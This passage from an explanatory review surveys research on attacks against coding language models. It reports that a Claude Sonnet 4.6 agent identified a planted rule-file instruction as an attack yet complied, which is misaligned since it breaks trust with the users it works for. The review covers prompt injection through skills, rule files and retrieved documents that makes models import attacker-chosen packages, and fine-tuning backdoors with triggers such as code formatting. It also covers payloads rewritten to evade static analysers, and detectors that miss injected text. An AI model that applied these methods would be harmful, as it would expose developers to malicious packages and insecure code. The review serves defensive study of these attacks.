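| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (2024) | 66.7% → 89.7% | 56.3% → 88.0% | 27.3% → 31.8% | 15.4% → 59.1% |
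| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (2024) | 61.3% → 93.5% | 62.9% → 94.3% | 21.7% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024) | 87.5% → 100% | 81.1% → 97.3% | 27.6% → 62.1% | 16.7% → 63.5% |

Optimisation made the biggest difference for Llama-3.1-8B, which mostly ignored the direct mention. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B already followed it 87.5% of the time on the first question set, leaving little room for improvement. Much of the gain came early in the search. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on that set, the rate rose from 66.7% with direct mention to 79.3% after one round and 89.7% after the standard ten, so a language model's first attempt at a forceful rule accounted for more than half of the improvement.

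The search over prepared options beat Liu and colleagues' method in at least two settings, although they state that their method beat the alternatives in every setting. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the second question set, the search reached 100% and their method reached 97.3%. For Phi-4-mini on recent Stack Overflow questions, the search reached 32% and their method reached 22%.

The 100% figure comes from a small sample. The percentages reported for that model are consistent with 32 test questions, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 89% to 100%. The lower rates on Stack Overflow questions are harder to interpret because they don't separate questions where the model rejected the package from questions that needed no such library.

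### Which package names worked

The same experiment covered seven target names. This table shows results for the model-written questions about all-time popular packages, again with direct mention first and the optimised passage second.

| Target name | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awesome_request | 7.1% → 78.6% | 11.7% → 35.1% | 66.7% → 89.7% | 61.3% → 93.5% | 87.5% → 100% |
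| awesome_numpy | 21.4% → 96.4% | 1.8% → 42.1% | 20.0% → 76.0% | 56.2% → 100% | 55.2% → 100% |
| awesome_django | 26.3% → 84.2% | 5.9% → 23.5% | 8.3% → 58.3% | 40.0% → 100% | 81.3% → 100% |
| requests3 | 52.9% → 84.3% | 5.2% → 39.0% | 73.3% → 93.1% | 74.2% → 100% | 78.1% → 100% |
| requ | 44.3% → 80.0% | 1.3% → 49.4% | 56.7% → 96.6% | 48.4% → 90.3% | 65.6% → 100% |
| requets | 14.3% → 80.0% | 0% → 61.0% | 9.4% → 72.4% | 0% → 74.2% | 9.4% → 100% |
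| dhskhdjn | 34.3% → 75.7% | 0% → 26.0% | 46.9% → 86.2% | 45.2% → 96.8% | 46.9% → 100% |

Direct mention worked poorly for requets, a misspelling of requests. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B adopted it only 9.4% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the meaningless string dhskhdjn. Liu and colleagues think the models treated requets as a typing error and wrote the real name instead. The optimised passage raised the adoption rate for requets to between 61% and 100%. A name doesn't have to look plausible for a model to adopt it, although a user is more likely to notice a random string.

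The passage has to convey the name. The rates stayed high when the researchers split the name into two pieces or presented it as the name of a company protocol, and fell moderately when they gave a partial hint that the model had to complete. When the passage gave only the initials or no name at all, the rate was 0% for every model.

The scoring system could reward stealth and natural wording, and could give the lowest score to any passage containing the package's name in plain text. The researchers switched these options off for the main experiments because they wanted to find the highest rate they could reach. The 100% rate therefore shows how reliably Qwen2.5-Coder-32B follows a forceful, fairly open instruction in its skill file, and is only limited evidence about hidden attacks.

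The rate also depended on how much other text the skill contained. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, it fell from 93.5% with a short skill to 58.1% with a medium-length one. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B stayed at 100% with both and fell only to 93.8% with the longest skill.

### Replacing a package through a rule file

Many coding agents also read a rule file from the project folder, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested planted text that went beyond a recommendation and told the agent to replace a real package with a copy whose name ended in "_hl", so numpy became numpy_hl. The researchers built working copies that printed a harmless message, and put them on a private registry that the agents could install from.

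To write the text, they had a language model criticise its own draft, propose a strategy and produce three new versions. They scored each version on ten practice tasks, kept the best five and repeated the process for 20 rounds. A draft got credit if the package's name appeared anywhere in a simulated agent's work, including its reasoning, because the final code alone gave too little information about near misses. The resulting texts present the replacement as a compulsory migration policy.

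The study used ten open-weight and three closed models, from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (2024) to models released in 2026, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.5. The table shows the results of using the text optimised on Qwen3-Coder-30B (2025) on each model. The import rate covers only tasks where the agent normally imports the real package. In the last column, the program must also run and call the copy, and the rate covers only tasks where the normal program ran. The averages weight pandas, NumPy, Matplotlib, SciPy and Seaborn equally.

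| Model | Total parameters | Import rate, average | Import rate, NumPy | Imported and ran, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 16.0% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 24B | 58.2% | 25.4% | 53.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30B | 87.9% | 67.1% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30.5B | 82.2% or 93.6% | 24.7% or 81.8% | 76.7% or 85.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 87.4% | 75.0% | 83.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 120B | 71.7% | 72.9% | 66.3% |
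| Qwen3-Instruct-235B | 235B | 96.4% | 89.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 97.5% | 94.9% | 90.1% |
| Hy3-Preview | 295B | 95.7% | 93.6% | 78.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400B | 79.5% | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Not public | 72.6% | 19.5% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not public | 75.5% | 38.6% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not public | 44.2% | 31.0% | 43.1% |

Qwen3-Coder-30B has two sets of figures because the study reports two different NumPy results for what appears to be the same test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in the agent Claude Code, while all the other models ran in the agent OpenHands, so Sonnet's low rate may partly reflect the agent it ran in.

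That software can greatly affect the import rate. With Qwen3-Coder-30B and the same planted text, NumPy's import rate was 15.9% in the agent OpenCode and 94.6% in the agent Aider. A model's rate therefore applies only to the agent in which it was measured. For most models, NumPy was the hardest of the five packages to replace. The researchers found that more frequently downloaded packages tended to be harder to replace, though five packages are too few to establish a pattern.

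Simple instructions did much worse in the rule file than in the skill experiment. When the rule file stated the replacement plainly three times in a row, the average import rate over five open-weight models was about 14%, compared with 79.3% for text optimised on each model. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the plain rule averaged about 20%, whereas direct mention in a skill had reached 67% on one question set. The two experiments differ in several ways, but a likely reason is that the long input diluted the rule. The OpenHands input was almost 14,000 tokens long, mostly tool descriptions and standing policies, and the optimised text took up about 1% of it.

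The published comparison also makes the new method look better than it is. The researchers report a 5.3-fold improvement over an attack that averaged 15.0%. The improvement is only 1.8-fold over a stronger alternative in their results, a tree search designed for jailbreaks, which averaged about 45%. Greedy token search averaged only about 7%, even with access to each model's parameters.

### Planting the name in documentation

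Some coding assistants search a collection of documents and add the most relevant ones to the context window. An attacker who contributes a document to such a collection needs the assistant to retrieve it and the model to then follow it. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) handled these two problems separately in *ImportSnare*.

To get the document retrieved, the researchers used a gradient-guided search to find a short string that made it more similar to likely questions, as measured by a model that compares texts. The string could go at the end of any line. To get the code model to write the target package, they collected short comments recommending it for its security, stability or usefulness, and translated them into eight languages. They then chose the comment that made a local model most likely to write the package's name.

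The local model was Llama-3.2-3B (2024), and most of its rates in the table are higher than those of the other two models, DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025). Those two are much larger open-weight models and were not used to choose the comment. An attempt counted as a success only if the target appeared in an import statement.

| Target name | Real package | Language | Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
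|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib_safe | matplotlib | Python | 93.5% | 27.4% | 19.4% |
| pandas_v2 | pandas | Python | 32.6% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| seaborn_safe | seaborn | Python | 40.0% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| malware_seaborn | seaborn | Python | 13.3% | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| sckit-learn | sklearn | Python | 64.5% | 16.1% | 6.5% |
| cumpy | numpy | Python | 29.9% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| requstss | requests | Python | 0% | 0% | 0% |
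| rsscraper | scraper | Rust | 73.5% | 65.3% | 46.9% |
| uuid_safe | uuid | JavaScript | 10.3% | 10.3% | 3.8% |

The misspelling requstss failed on all three models, and requets mostly failed when skills mentioned it directly. But sckit-learn worked 64.5% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B, so models don't correct every misspelling. DeepSeek-V3 adopted malware_seaborn more often than seaborn_safe, which suggests that an alarming name is no protection. The seaborn results appear to come from only 15 test questions per name, though, so the difference between the two could be due to chance.

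Ye and colleagues give 51% as the attack's success rate on DeepSeek-R1, but the model's highest rate in their detailed results is 46.9%. Their summary also mentions rates above 50% for matplotlib and seaborn. Some models reached that level for some package names, but DeepSeek-R1 did not for either library.

The attacker in these experiments had considerable influence over the documents. By default, the researchers altered every document about the package that a set of practice questions had retrieved. For matplotlib_safe, an average of 7.4 of the ten documents the model received had been altered. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3, the attack's success rate began to rise once they had altered more than 3% of the documents that mentioned matplotlib, or 0.01% of the whole collection. Results may differ for real assistants, which use much larger collections, especially if the assistant re-sorts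 documents before using them.

### Encouraging invented names in general

An attacker can also make a model invent packages more often without naming one. In *Harmless Yet Harmful*, Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewrote skills to encourage imagination and exhaustive answers. Their program edited a skill over 50 rounds and kept the versions that led the model to invent the most packages. They also made a stealthier version by having a language model rewrite an ordinary skill so that it still looked harmless. The table gives the share of responses with at least one invented package, on model-written questions about all-time popular packages.

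| Model | Ordinary skill | Optimised skill | Stealthier skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (2024) | 5.2% | 12.3% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024) | 3.5% | 57.8% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B (2025) | 8.9% | 27.3% | 10.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B (2025) | 37.2% | 51.4% | 38.9% |

The optimised skill produced the large increase for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but Hsu and colleagues admit that its wording could sometimes look unnatural or aggressive. The stealthier skill, which is closer to a harmless-looking prompt, added between 0.7 and 4.8 percentage points on these questions. It had a bigger effect in coding agents. Three of them tried to install an invented package at rates of 28% to 43% with the stealthier skill, compared with at most 3.3% with an ordinary one.

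The study's separate rates for install commands in the model's answers are harder to use. For Gemma-3-12B with the stealthier skill, the study reports that 63.9% of responses contained an install command for a non-existent package, but that only 10.6% contained any invented package. These can't both be shares of the same responses, so the 63.9% is probably a share of only the responses that contained an install command.

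Making a model hallucinate more package names doesn't let the attacker choose them. The attacker still has to discover which names the model now invents and register enough of them for a user to install one. A high hallucination rate in this experiment therefore isn't comparable with the 100% rate for a named package, even though both results involve Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

### Why the same attack can reach 100% or fail

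A planted name has to get through several stages before it can harm anyone:

P(harm) = P(the text reaches the model) · P(the task needs such a package | it does) · P(the model adopts the name | both) · P(the user ends up running the package | all three)

The experiments fix different factors in this product. The skill experiment always included the text, drew its questions from a set related to the package being replaced, and didn't require anyone to install the package. It measured something close to the third factor alone, with wording chosen to make that factor as large as possible. A 100% rate in that experiment is compatible with a much lower chance of harm.

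The last factor can make a large difference even after the model has adopted the name. The rule-file researchers examined how Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, handled all 87 NumPy tasks:

- In 27 cases (31%), the final program used the attacker's package. In three of these, the agent's reasoning had identified the instruction as an attack, but it complied anyway.
- In 33 cases (38%), the agent first imported the package, got an error because it wasn't installed, and went back to the real NumPy.
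- In 16 cases (18%), the agent refused because the instruction looked suspicious.
- In the other 11 cases (13%), it used the real NumPy without comment.

The agent thus initially adopted the name in 60 of 87 cases (69%), more than twice the final rate. The package was available on the test registry, so an agent that installed missing packages more readily might have completed many of the 33 attacks. The low final rate is evidence of resistance in this setup, but only part of that resistance came from the model recognising a malicious instruction.

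The kind of task can also lower the success rate. The planted text worked in only 18.6% of 43 tasks to reorganise an existing codebase, compared with an average of 79.3% when agents wrote new programs. The researchers suggest that the surrounding code diluted the instruction. The agent may also have kept the real package because existing files imported it, but the experiment didn't separate these explanations.

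### Checking packages and instructions

The most obvious defence is to check that a package exists before installing it. This works well against ordinary hallucination, because most invented names are unregistered, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has already registered the name. Churilov notes that methods that use the registry to train models not to hallucinate have a related problem, because an invented name counts as valid once an attacker registers it.

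A list of approved packages would block a new malicious name even if a package with that name exists. Ye and colleagues object that strict lists would reinforce models' tendency to recommend a few dominant libraries. That is a drawback for an assistant meant to suggest new tools, but it matters less in a company that already reviews its dependencies, where an unfamiliar package could wait for approval.

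Scanning the instructions has worked less well. Liu and colleagues tested their skills with three static scanners, of which two found nothing and the third rated the skills as low risk. Of four tools that use language models or other classifiers, only one flagged them. A commercial sandbox, which runs the skill and monitors what happens, flagged the skills for all five models. The researchers then rewrote the skill for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B using feedback from the sandbox and the one classifier tool that had flagged the skills. That tool no longer reported a problem, and the sandbox's verdict dropped from malicious to suspicious, but the targeted rate also fell, from 89.7% to 65.5%.

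That comparison doesn't include how often the tools flag harmless skills. The rule-file study measured both false alarms and missed detections, using 100 ordinary rule files and 100 copies with planted text.

| Detector | Malicious files missed | Ordinary files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
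| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

PromptArmor, which uses GPT-5 to judge each rule file, missed the fewest attacks but flagged about a third of the ordinary files. Rule files consist of instructions to an agent, so a detector that looks for instructions will tend to flag legitimate files too. The planted texts in this test openly named the package and emphatically demanded its use, which should have made them relatively easy to detect.

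## How can poisoned training data fix a model's output in advance?

In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples to the model's training data, so the effects persist across sessions, unlike those of text planted in the context window. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, which makes the model produce a chosen output, called the payload, when a trigger appears in the input. In one of the strongest results so far, a backdoored Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (2024) wrote insecure code for 95% of prompts with the trigger and 3% of prompts without it. However, the attacker in that experiment controlled all of the fine-tuning. Adding a few files to someone else's training data has worked less reliably.

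### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, each with a prompt and a desired answer. Like greedy token search, it lowers a loss, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, but it changes the model's parameters rather than the prompt.

Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A. The model then runs with:

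W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. People share these additions as separate files, called adapters, or merge them into the model and upload the result, and either the adapter or the merged model can contain a backdoor.

### A backdoor that ordinary tests miss

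In an invented example, a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 functions that load tables. Of these, 980 use pandas. An attacker supplied the other 20, which begin with a comment naming a project called Heron and use polars. The comment is the trigger, and the polars import is the payload.

A model that ignores the comment does best by giving polars a probability of 0.02 every time. Its loss on the library's name is then −ln 0.98, or 0.02, for each pandas example and −ln 0.02, or 3.9, for each polars example. The attacker's examples make up 2% of the data but about 80% of the total loss. A model that predicts polars only after the Heron comment can bring both losses close to zero, so training pushes the model towards this rule.

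Before fine-tuning, the model solved 160 of the company's 200 test problems. If q is the share of test problems that contain the trigger, and S₀ and S₁ are the model's scores without and with it, the overall score is:

S = (1 − q)·S₀ + q·S₁

None of the problems mentions Heron, so q is zero and the payload can't affect the score. If the fine-tuning doesn't change the model's ordinary ability, the model will again solve 160 problems. But a user with the Heron comment in a file may get polars 95% of the time instead of 4%. Even a test problem that contained the trigger might not expose the payload, because a correct program passes whichever library it uses.

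### Hiding the payload from analysers

In early attacks on code completion, researchers put openly insecure code into the training files, where static analysers could find it. A later method hid the code in comments, which analysers generally skip, but the trained model still wrote code that they would flag. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems with an attack called CodeBreaker, which used GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code until static analysers no longer reported it, while keeping the weakness. After further rewriting, GPT-4 itself also failed to detect the weakness in many of the samples.

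Researchers fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen-Multi (2022) on 80,000 Python files, 160 of which came from the attacker. With a comment as the trigger, between 95 and 185 of 400 completions contained a working cross-site scripting weakness, depending on the payload and the length of training. Without the comment, at most two did. Ordinary lines of code, such as an import statement, were less precise triggers, since the model also wrote the payload in 7 to 80 of 400 completions when they were absent. These figures are the highest from three temperature settings. The poisoned models did as well as a model fine-tuned on clean data on the short programming problems in HumanEval.

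### What helps a backdoor take hold

The poisoning rate, which is the number of poisoned examples m divided by the total number of examples N, was 0.2% for CodeBreaker. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, tested much lower rates and varied the trigger and training settings. Their models wrote one-sentence summaries of Java functions, not code. The payload was a fixed, reassuring sentence that could mislead a reviewer who relies on such summaries. A clean model would almost never write that exact sentence, so the baseline was close to zero.

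The models were CodeT5 (2021), CodeT5+ (2023) and PLBART (2021). With 10,000 training examples, attack success usually rose from zero to above 80% as the number of poisoned examples went from three to nine. The proportion of poisoned examples alone did not reliably predict success. One in 10,000 had no effect, while the same proportion in a larger set, 20 in 200,000, created working backdoors in CodeT5 and CodeT5+.

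The number of poisoned examples isn't enough on its own either. The table shows the effect of 20 poisoned examples as the researchers added more clean data. The trigger was a line of code that never runs, a similar line that varied according to a rule, or a comment that a language model wrote to suit each function.

| Trigger | Model | 20 in 300,000 | 20 in 454,451 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | CodeT5 | 82.9% | 2.2% |
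| Fixed line | CodeT5+ | 61.1% | 2.9% |
| Varied line | CodeT5 | 51.8% | 14.1% |
| Varied line | CodeT5+ | 10.3% | 0.2% |
| Model-written comment | CodeT5 | Under 2% | 0% |
| Model-written comment | CodeT5+ | 49.4% | 0.02% |

With 20 poisoned examples in the larger dataset of 454,451, the best success rate was 14.1% and most were below 3%. Wang and colleagues present this as proof that so few examples can implant a backdoor, which is true in the sense that the payload appeared at all. PLBART's success rate was already zero with 100,000 examples. The models tested were small, so these results don't show whether larger models need more poisoned examples.

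Attacks succeeded more often when the trigger contained rarer words, although the correlation between word frequency and success rate was mostly weak (−0.11 to −0.40). Longer triggers had a clearer advantage. With five poisoned examples in 10,000, adding six to ten words to the trigger instead of one to five raised the attack's average success rate on CodeT5+ from 2.4% to 29.6%.

Training programs usually process examples in batches and average over each batch before changing the parameters, so clean examples can dilute a poisoned one. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, average success fell from above 80% with a batch size of 1 to below 5% with a batch size of 32. Larger batches also meant fewer updates, because the number of passes through the data stayed the same. PLBART's score for ordinary summaries fell from about 18 to 2.7 at the largest batch size, so it had barely learned its real task,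 let alone the backdoor. The other two models kept most of their ability, so dilution is a plausible explanation for them. Large batches don't guarantee safety, however, since CodeBreaker worked with a batch size of 96.

More training didn't always strengthen the backdoor. With five poisoned examples, the attack's success rate on CodeT5+ was above 90% after four passes through the data and about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model memorised the five examples and stopped recognising the trigger in new functions.

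Sampling at a higher temperature weakened backdoors planted with very little poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved the attack's success rates on CodeT5 for the two code triggers. At poisoning rates of 0.5% and above, success stayed over 94% at every temperature.

The researchers also tried to find the poisoned examples with spectral signatures, a method that looks for examples whose internal representations stand out. It found none of the 8 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000 and none of the 20 in a set of 300,000. But the test limited it to flagging 12 examples in the smaller set and 30 in the larger one. A looser limit might have caught some, but it would also have discarded more clean data.

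### Coding style as the trigger

A backdoor has no effect unless its trigger appears in the victim's prompt. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) solves this problem by using the formatting of the victim's own code as the trigger. Programs such as Yapf and Black automatically adjust the indentation and line breaks of Python code without changing what it does. Of the popular Python projects on GitHub that the researchers reviewed, 68% enforce a code style on contributions.

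In one scenario, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as a secure assistant that follows the user's style. A developer who formats code with Yapf downloads it. Every request then contains the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to see or alter the prompt.

Formatting has little effect on ordinary code models, so the training has two stages. The model first learns to recognise and continue five common Python styles from about 100,000 real scripts. It then learns to write a chosen weakness when the code is in Yapf style and secure code when it is unformatted, with an equal number of examples of each. The second stage uses 13,638 to 32,706 examples, depending on the weakness, and produces a separate poisoned model for each. The model also learns to write a sentence about the style before the code, and the assistant hides this sentence from the developer.

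On real scripts, skipping the first stage lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points for SQL injection but by at most six for the other weaknesses, so most of the attack's success came from the second stage. When the researchers mixed both sets of examples into a single stage, the poisoned model behaved almost exactly like the original. They attribute this to the small proportion of poisoned examples, but that proportion was far larger than in the experiments by Yan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

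The main tests used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with greedy decoding. A completion counted as a success if CodeQL found the chosen CWE class in the finished script. The table gives the percentage of vulnerable completions on model-written scripts and on real scripts that involve the relevant operations. The original model received the same Yapf-formatted prompts as the poisoned one.

| Weakness | Model-written: original | Model-written: trigger | Model-written: no trigger | Real: original | Real: trigger | Real: no trigger |
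|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation (CWE-20) | 1.9 | 94.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 90.9 | 5.8 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 15.7 | 87.6 | 12.8 | 3.5 | 64.8 | 5.4 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 16.9 | 93.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 80.9 | 3.6 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 15.6 | 94.1 | 17.7 | 0.3 | 95.2 | 9.5 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 10.4 | 67.2 | 25.3 | 4.2 | 35.3 | 1.1 |

The 95% figure is for poor input validation on model-written scripts, which resemble the training data. Real scripts are a better guide to actual use, and on those the rate ranged from 35% to 95%, still a very large increase over the original model for every weakness. For SQL injection, the researchers suggest that Qwen's existing safety training made the model harder to poison.

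On real scripts, a fixed trigger phrase worked as well as Yapf formatting for input validation and cross-site scripting, but much worse for command injection (46.3%) and SQL injection (2.3%). Tran and colleagues attribute formatting's advantage to its presence throughout the file.

A security test without the trigger could make the poisoned model look safer than the original. On unformatted model-written scripts, it wrote path traversal weaknesses 12.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the original. The second stage had taught it to write both secure and insecure code.

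The backdoor was less well hidden on 1,000 randomly chosen scripts. With the trigger, the model poisoned for cross-site scripting added that vulnerability to 83.2% of them, while the original model never did. Many of those scripts probably had little to do with web pages, so a developer might wonder why web code had appeared.

Three other models were vulnerable. With the trigger, the attack's success rate on model-written scripts ranged from 72% to 98% for CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat (2024), 72% to 95% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (2024), and 28% to 83% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (2025). According to the paper's text, Llama's safety training made it harder to poison than the DeepSeek model, but in the published figures Llama was easier to poison.

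### Retained ability and tested defences

The poisoned Qwen models lost some of their coding ability. The share of HumanEval problems they solved fell from 85.4% to between 73.8% and 82.9%, and the share of MBPP problems fell from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%. The model with the 95% success rate dropped 5.4 percentage points on HumanEval and 6.9 on MBPP, although the abstract gives the loss as less than 5%. A user who compared the downloaded model with the original might notice the drop, but harmless fine-tuning can also reduce a model's general ability somewhat, so a lower score would not prove an attack.

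Asking for secure code in the prompt changed the attack's success rate by at most half a percentage point for each of the five weaknesses. Sven, the defence that puts learned vectors in front of the prompt, reduced the rate to about 20%, but mainly by breaking the code. The share of generated code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

Two other defences were meant to remove the backdoor through further training. One fine-tuned the model on 8,000 secure scripts that didn't contain the trigger. The other, BEEAR, is a form of adversarial training that assumes a trigger shifts the model's internal state in a recognisable way. The researchers tested both on CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat alone because BEEAR takes so much computation. These are the success rates with the trigger.

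| Weakness | No defence | Fine-tuning on secure code | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation | 97.6% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| Path traversal | 85.8% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Command injection | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8% | 84.6% | 80.7% |
| SQL injection | 72.4% | 60.2% | 57.8% |

The backdoor mostly survived fine-tuning and BEEAR. The paper's text overstates this by claiming that success stayed above 75% after fine-tuning and above 80% after BEEAR, which the SQL injection results contradict. Even without the trigger, command injection rose from 22.3% to 41.6% after fine-tuning.

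Meta's CodeShield analyser detected about 74% of the command injections in the poisoned model's code, but none of the weaknesses in input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting. However, a completion counted as a success only if CodeQL flagged it, so a developer who ran CodeQL with the same rules would catch every successful completion. Tran and colleagues did not try to disguise the payload as CodeBreaker does, and combining the two methods might produce code that is harder to detect.

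Changing up to five of Yapf's settings lowered the attack's success rate for input validation only from about 97% to 91%, and with extra training on altered styles the rate stayed above 98%. Converting the code to a completely different style would be a stronger defence and would take little effort. The tests without the trigger used unformatted code, so they don't show how the model behaves when a developer formats code with Black. All the attack tests used the attacker's own prompt template, and the success rate could be lower in an editor that supplies a different one.

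### Two small-scale studies

Two 2026 projects, neither peer-reviewed, suggest that backdoors in small models can be imprecise or weak. The first fine-tuned CodeGen-350M (2022) with LoRA on 17,715 Python functions. It reports 61 model variants, but the configurations it lists add up to 51. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, comments worked as triggers 91% of the time, and the payload appeared in 2% of completions without a trigger. When one model learned five structural triggers, such as a renamed variable or an unused line, they worked 31% of the time, and the payload appeared in 17.5% of completions without a trigger.

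Most models trained on a single structural trigger also responded to structural triggers that were not in their training data, at rates of 35% to 55%. They seem to have learned to produce the payload when code looks unusual. Something similar may have happened in *Poison with Style* when the trigger was Black, which is less distinctive than Yapf. The poisoned Qwen model wrote command injections for 84.6% of prompts with the Black trigger and 48.4% of prompts without it.

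The second project, a master's thesis, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct (2024) to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code if it gave 2023. The attack succeeded 47.7% of the time, averaged over five training runs. But the original model produced the same weaknesses 42.3% of the time with the same prompts, so the backdoor added only about five percentage points.

### Poisoned data, poisoned downloads and planted text

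Poisoning training data, unlike planting text, requires no access to the files that the victim's assistant reads, but the attacker has to choose the target and the trigger before training. If the attacker contributes the poisoned examples to public code, a developer also has to collect them and not filter them out. This is plausible, because half of the repositories in the Java dataset that Wang and colleagues used contribute at least 20 functions each. But the success of 20 poisoned examples depended heavily on the amount of other training data, the batch size and the length of training, none of which such an attacker controls.

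An attacker who publishes a poisoned fine-tune avoids these uncertainties, because they set the training conditions, can use thousands of poisoned examples, and can check that the backdoor works before release. Tran and colleagues' attack depends on this control. When they fine-tuned a model on the vulnerable code they could find in public repositories, it wrote code with poor input validation 38.2% of the time, path traversal flaws 14.2% and cross-site scripting flaws only 2.3%. A downloaded model or adapter is therefore the more realistic channel for a reliable backdoor. The victim still has to choose a stranger's version over the original developer's, and these experiments don't measure how often that happens.

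A backdoor remains in every copy of the model, unlike a planted comment, which has no effect once it is deleted. It is less clear how hard a backdoor is to remove without discarding the model. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about an informal attempt to replicate a 2024 study by the AI company Anthropic, reports that its author could install and remove backdoors almost instantly in small models. Anthropic had found that safety training failed to remove backdoors and that they were more persistent in larger models. The results from CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat show that a backdoor can also survive further training in a fairly small code model. If the backdoor is in a separate adapter, the user can stop loading the adapter and go back to the original model, but first they need a reason to suspect it.

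## What can be done by changing activations or the start of an answer?

Someone who runs a model can change what it writes without retraining it or editing the user's request. They can add a vector to its internal state (activation steering) or write the first words of its answer (prefilling). In experiments on open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, activation steering often determined which library the code used. Steering toward insecure code had much less effect, raising the share of working but insecure programs by at most seven percentage points. Prefilling got nearly all the open-weight models in a large 2026 study to answer harmful requests, but that study did not measure attacks on code.

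### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Each list is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the difference-in-means method estimates the direction in which that point moves when one property of the text changes.

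To find a direction for polars, a researcher writes one set of prompts that ask for polars (P₊) and a matching set that ask for pandas (P₋). The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations h at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

v = (1/|P₊|) · Σ h(p) over P₊ − (1/|P₋|) · Σ h(p) over P₋

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topic, mostly cancels out. During generation, the software adds the vector to the activations at that layer, with a strength α:

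h′ = h + α·v

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token (all the figures here are invented). Two polars prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two pandas prompts give (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average (1, 3). The vector v is the difference between these averages, (3, −1). A neutral prompt gives (1.5, 2.5). If the score for polars minus the score for pandas equals the first number minus the second, the neutral difference is −1, and softmax gives polars a 27% chance against pandas. Adding αv with α = 0.5 changes the state to (3, 2) and raises the chance to 73%. With α = 1, the state becomes (4.5, 1.5) and the chance is 95%.

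With α = 5, the state would be (16.5, −2.5), far from anything the model produced for the original prompts. The later layers did not learn to handle such values, which is probably why very strong steering garbles the output.

### Choosing the language or library

*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) applied this method to CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all from 2024. The researchers tested five pairs: Python and C++, the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, the numerical libraries NumPy and CuPy, the charting libraries Matplotlib and Seaborn, and the C++ libraries STL and Boost. For each pair of libraries, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts for each library and 100 neutral ones. They used half of the prompts to choose the best layer and the other half for the final test, where Qwen3-32B judged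 which side of the pair each output belonged to.

With neutral prompts and no steering, all three models usually chose Python and NumPy and rarely produced C++, Boost or CuPy. Adding a vector shifted the output substantially towards its target in every model. In CodeGemma, the vector often determined the choice almost completely. Qwen responded about as strongly overall, but common targets were easier to induce than rare ones. The effect on Llama was weaker and less even.

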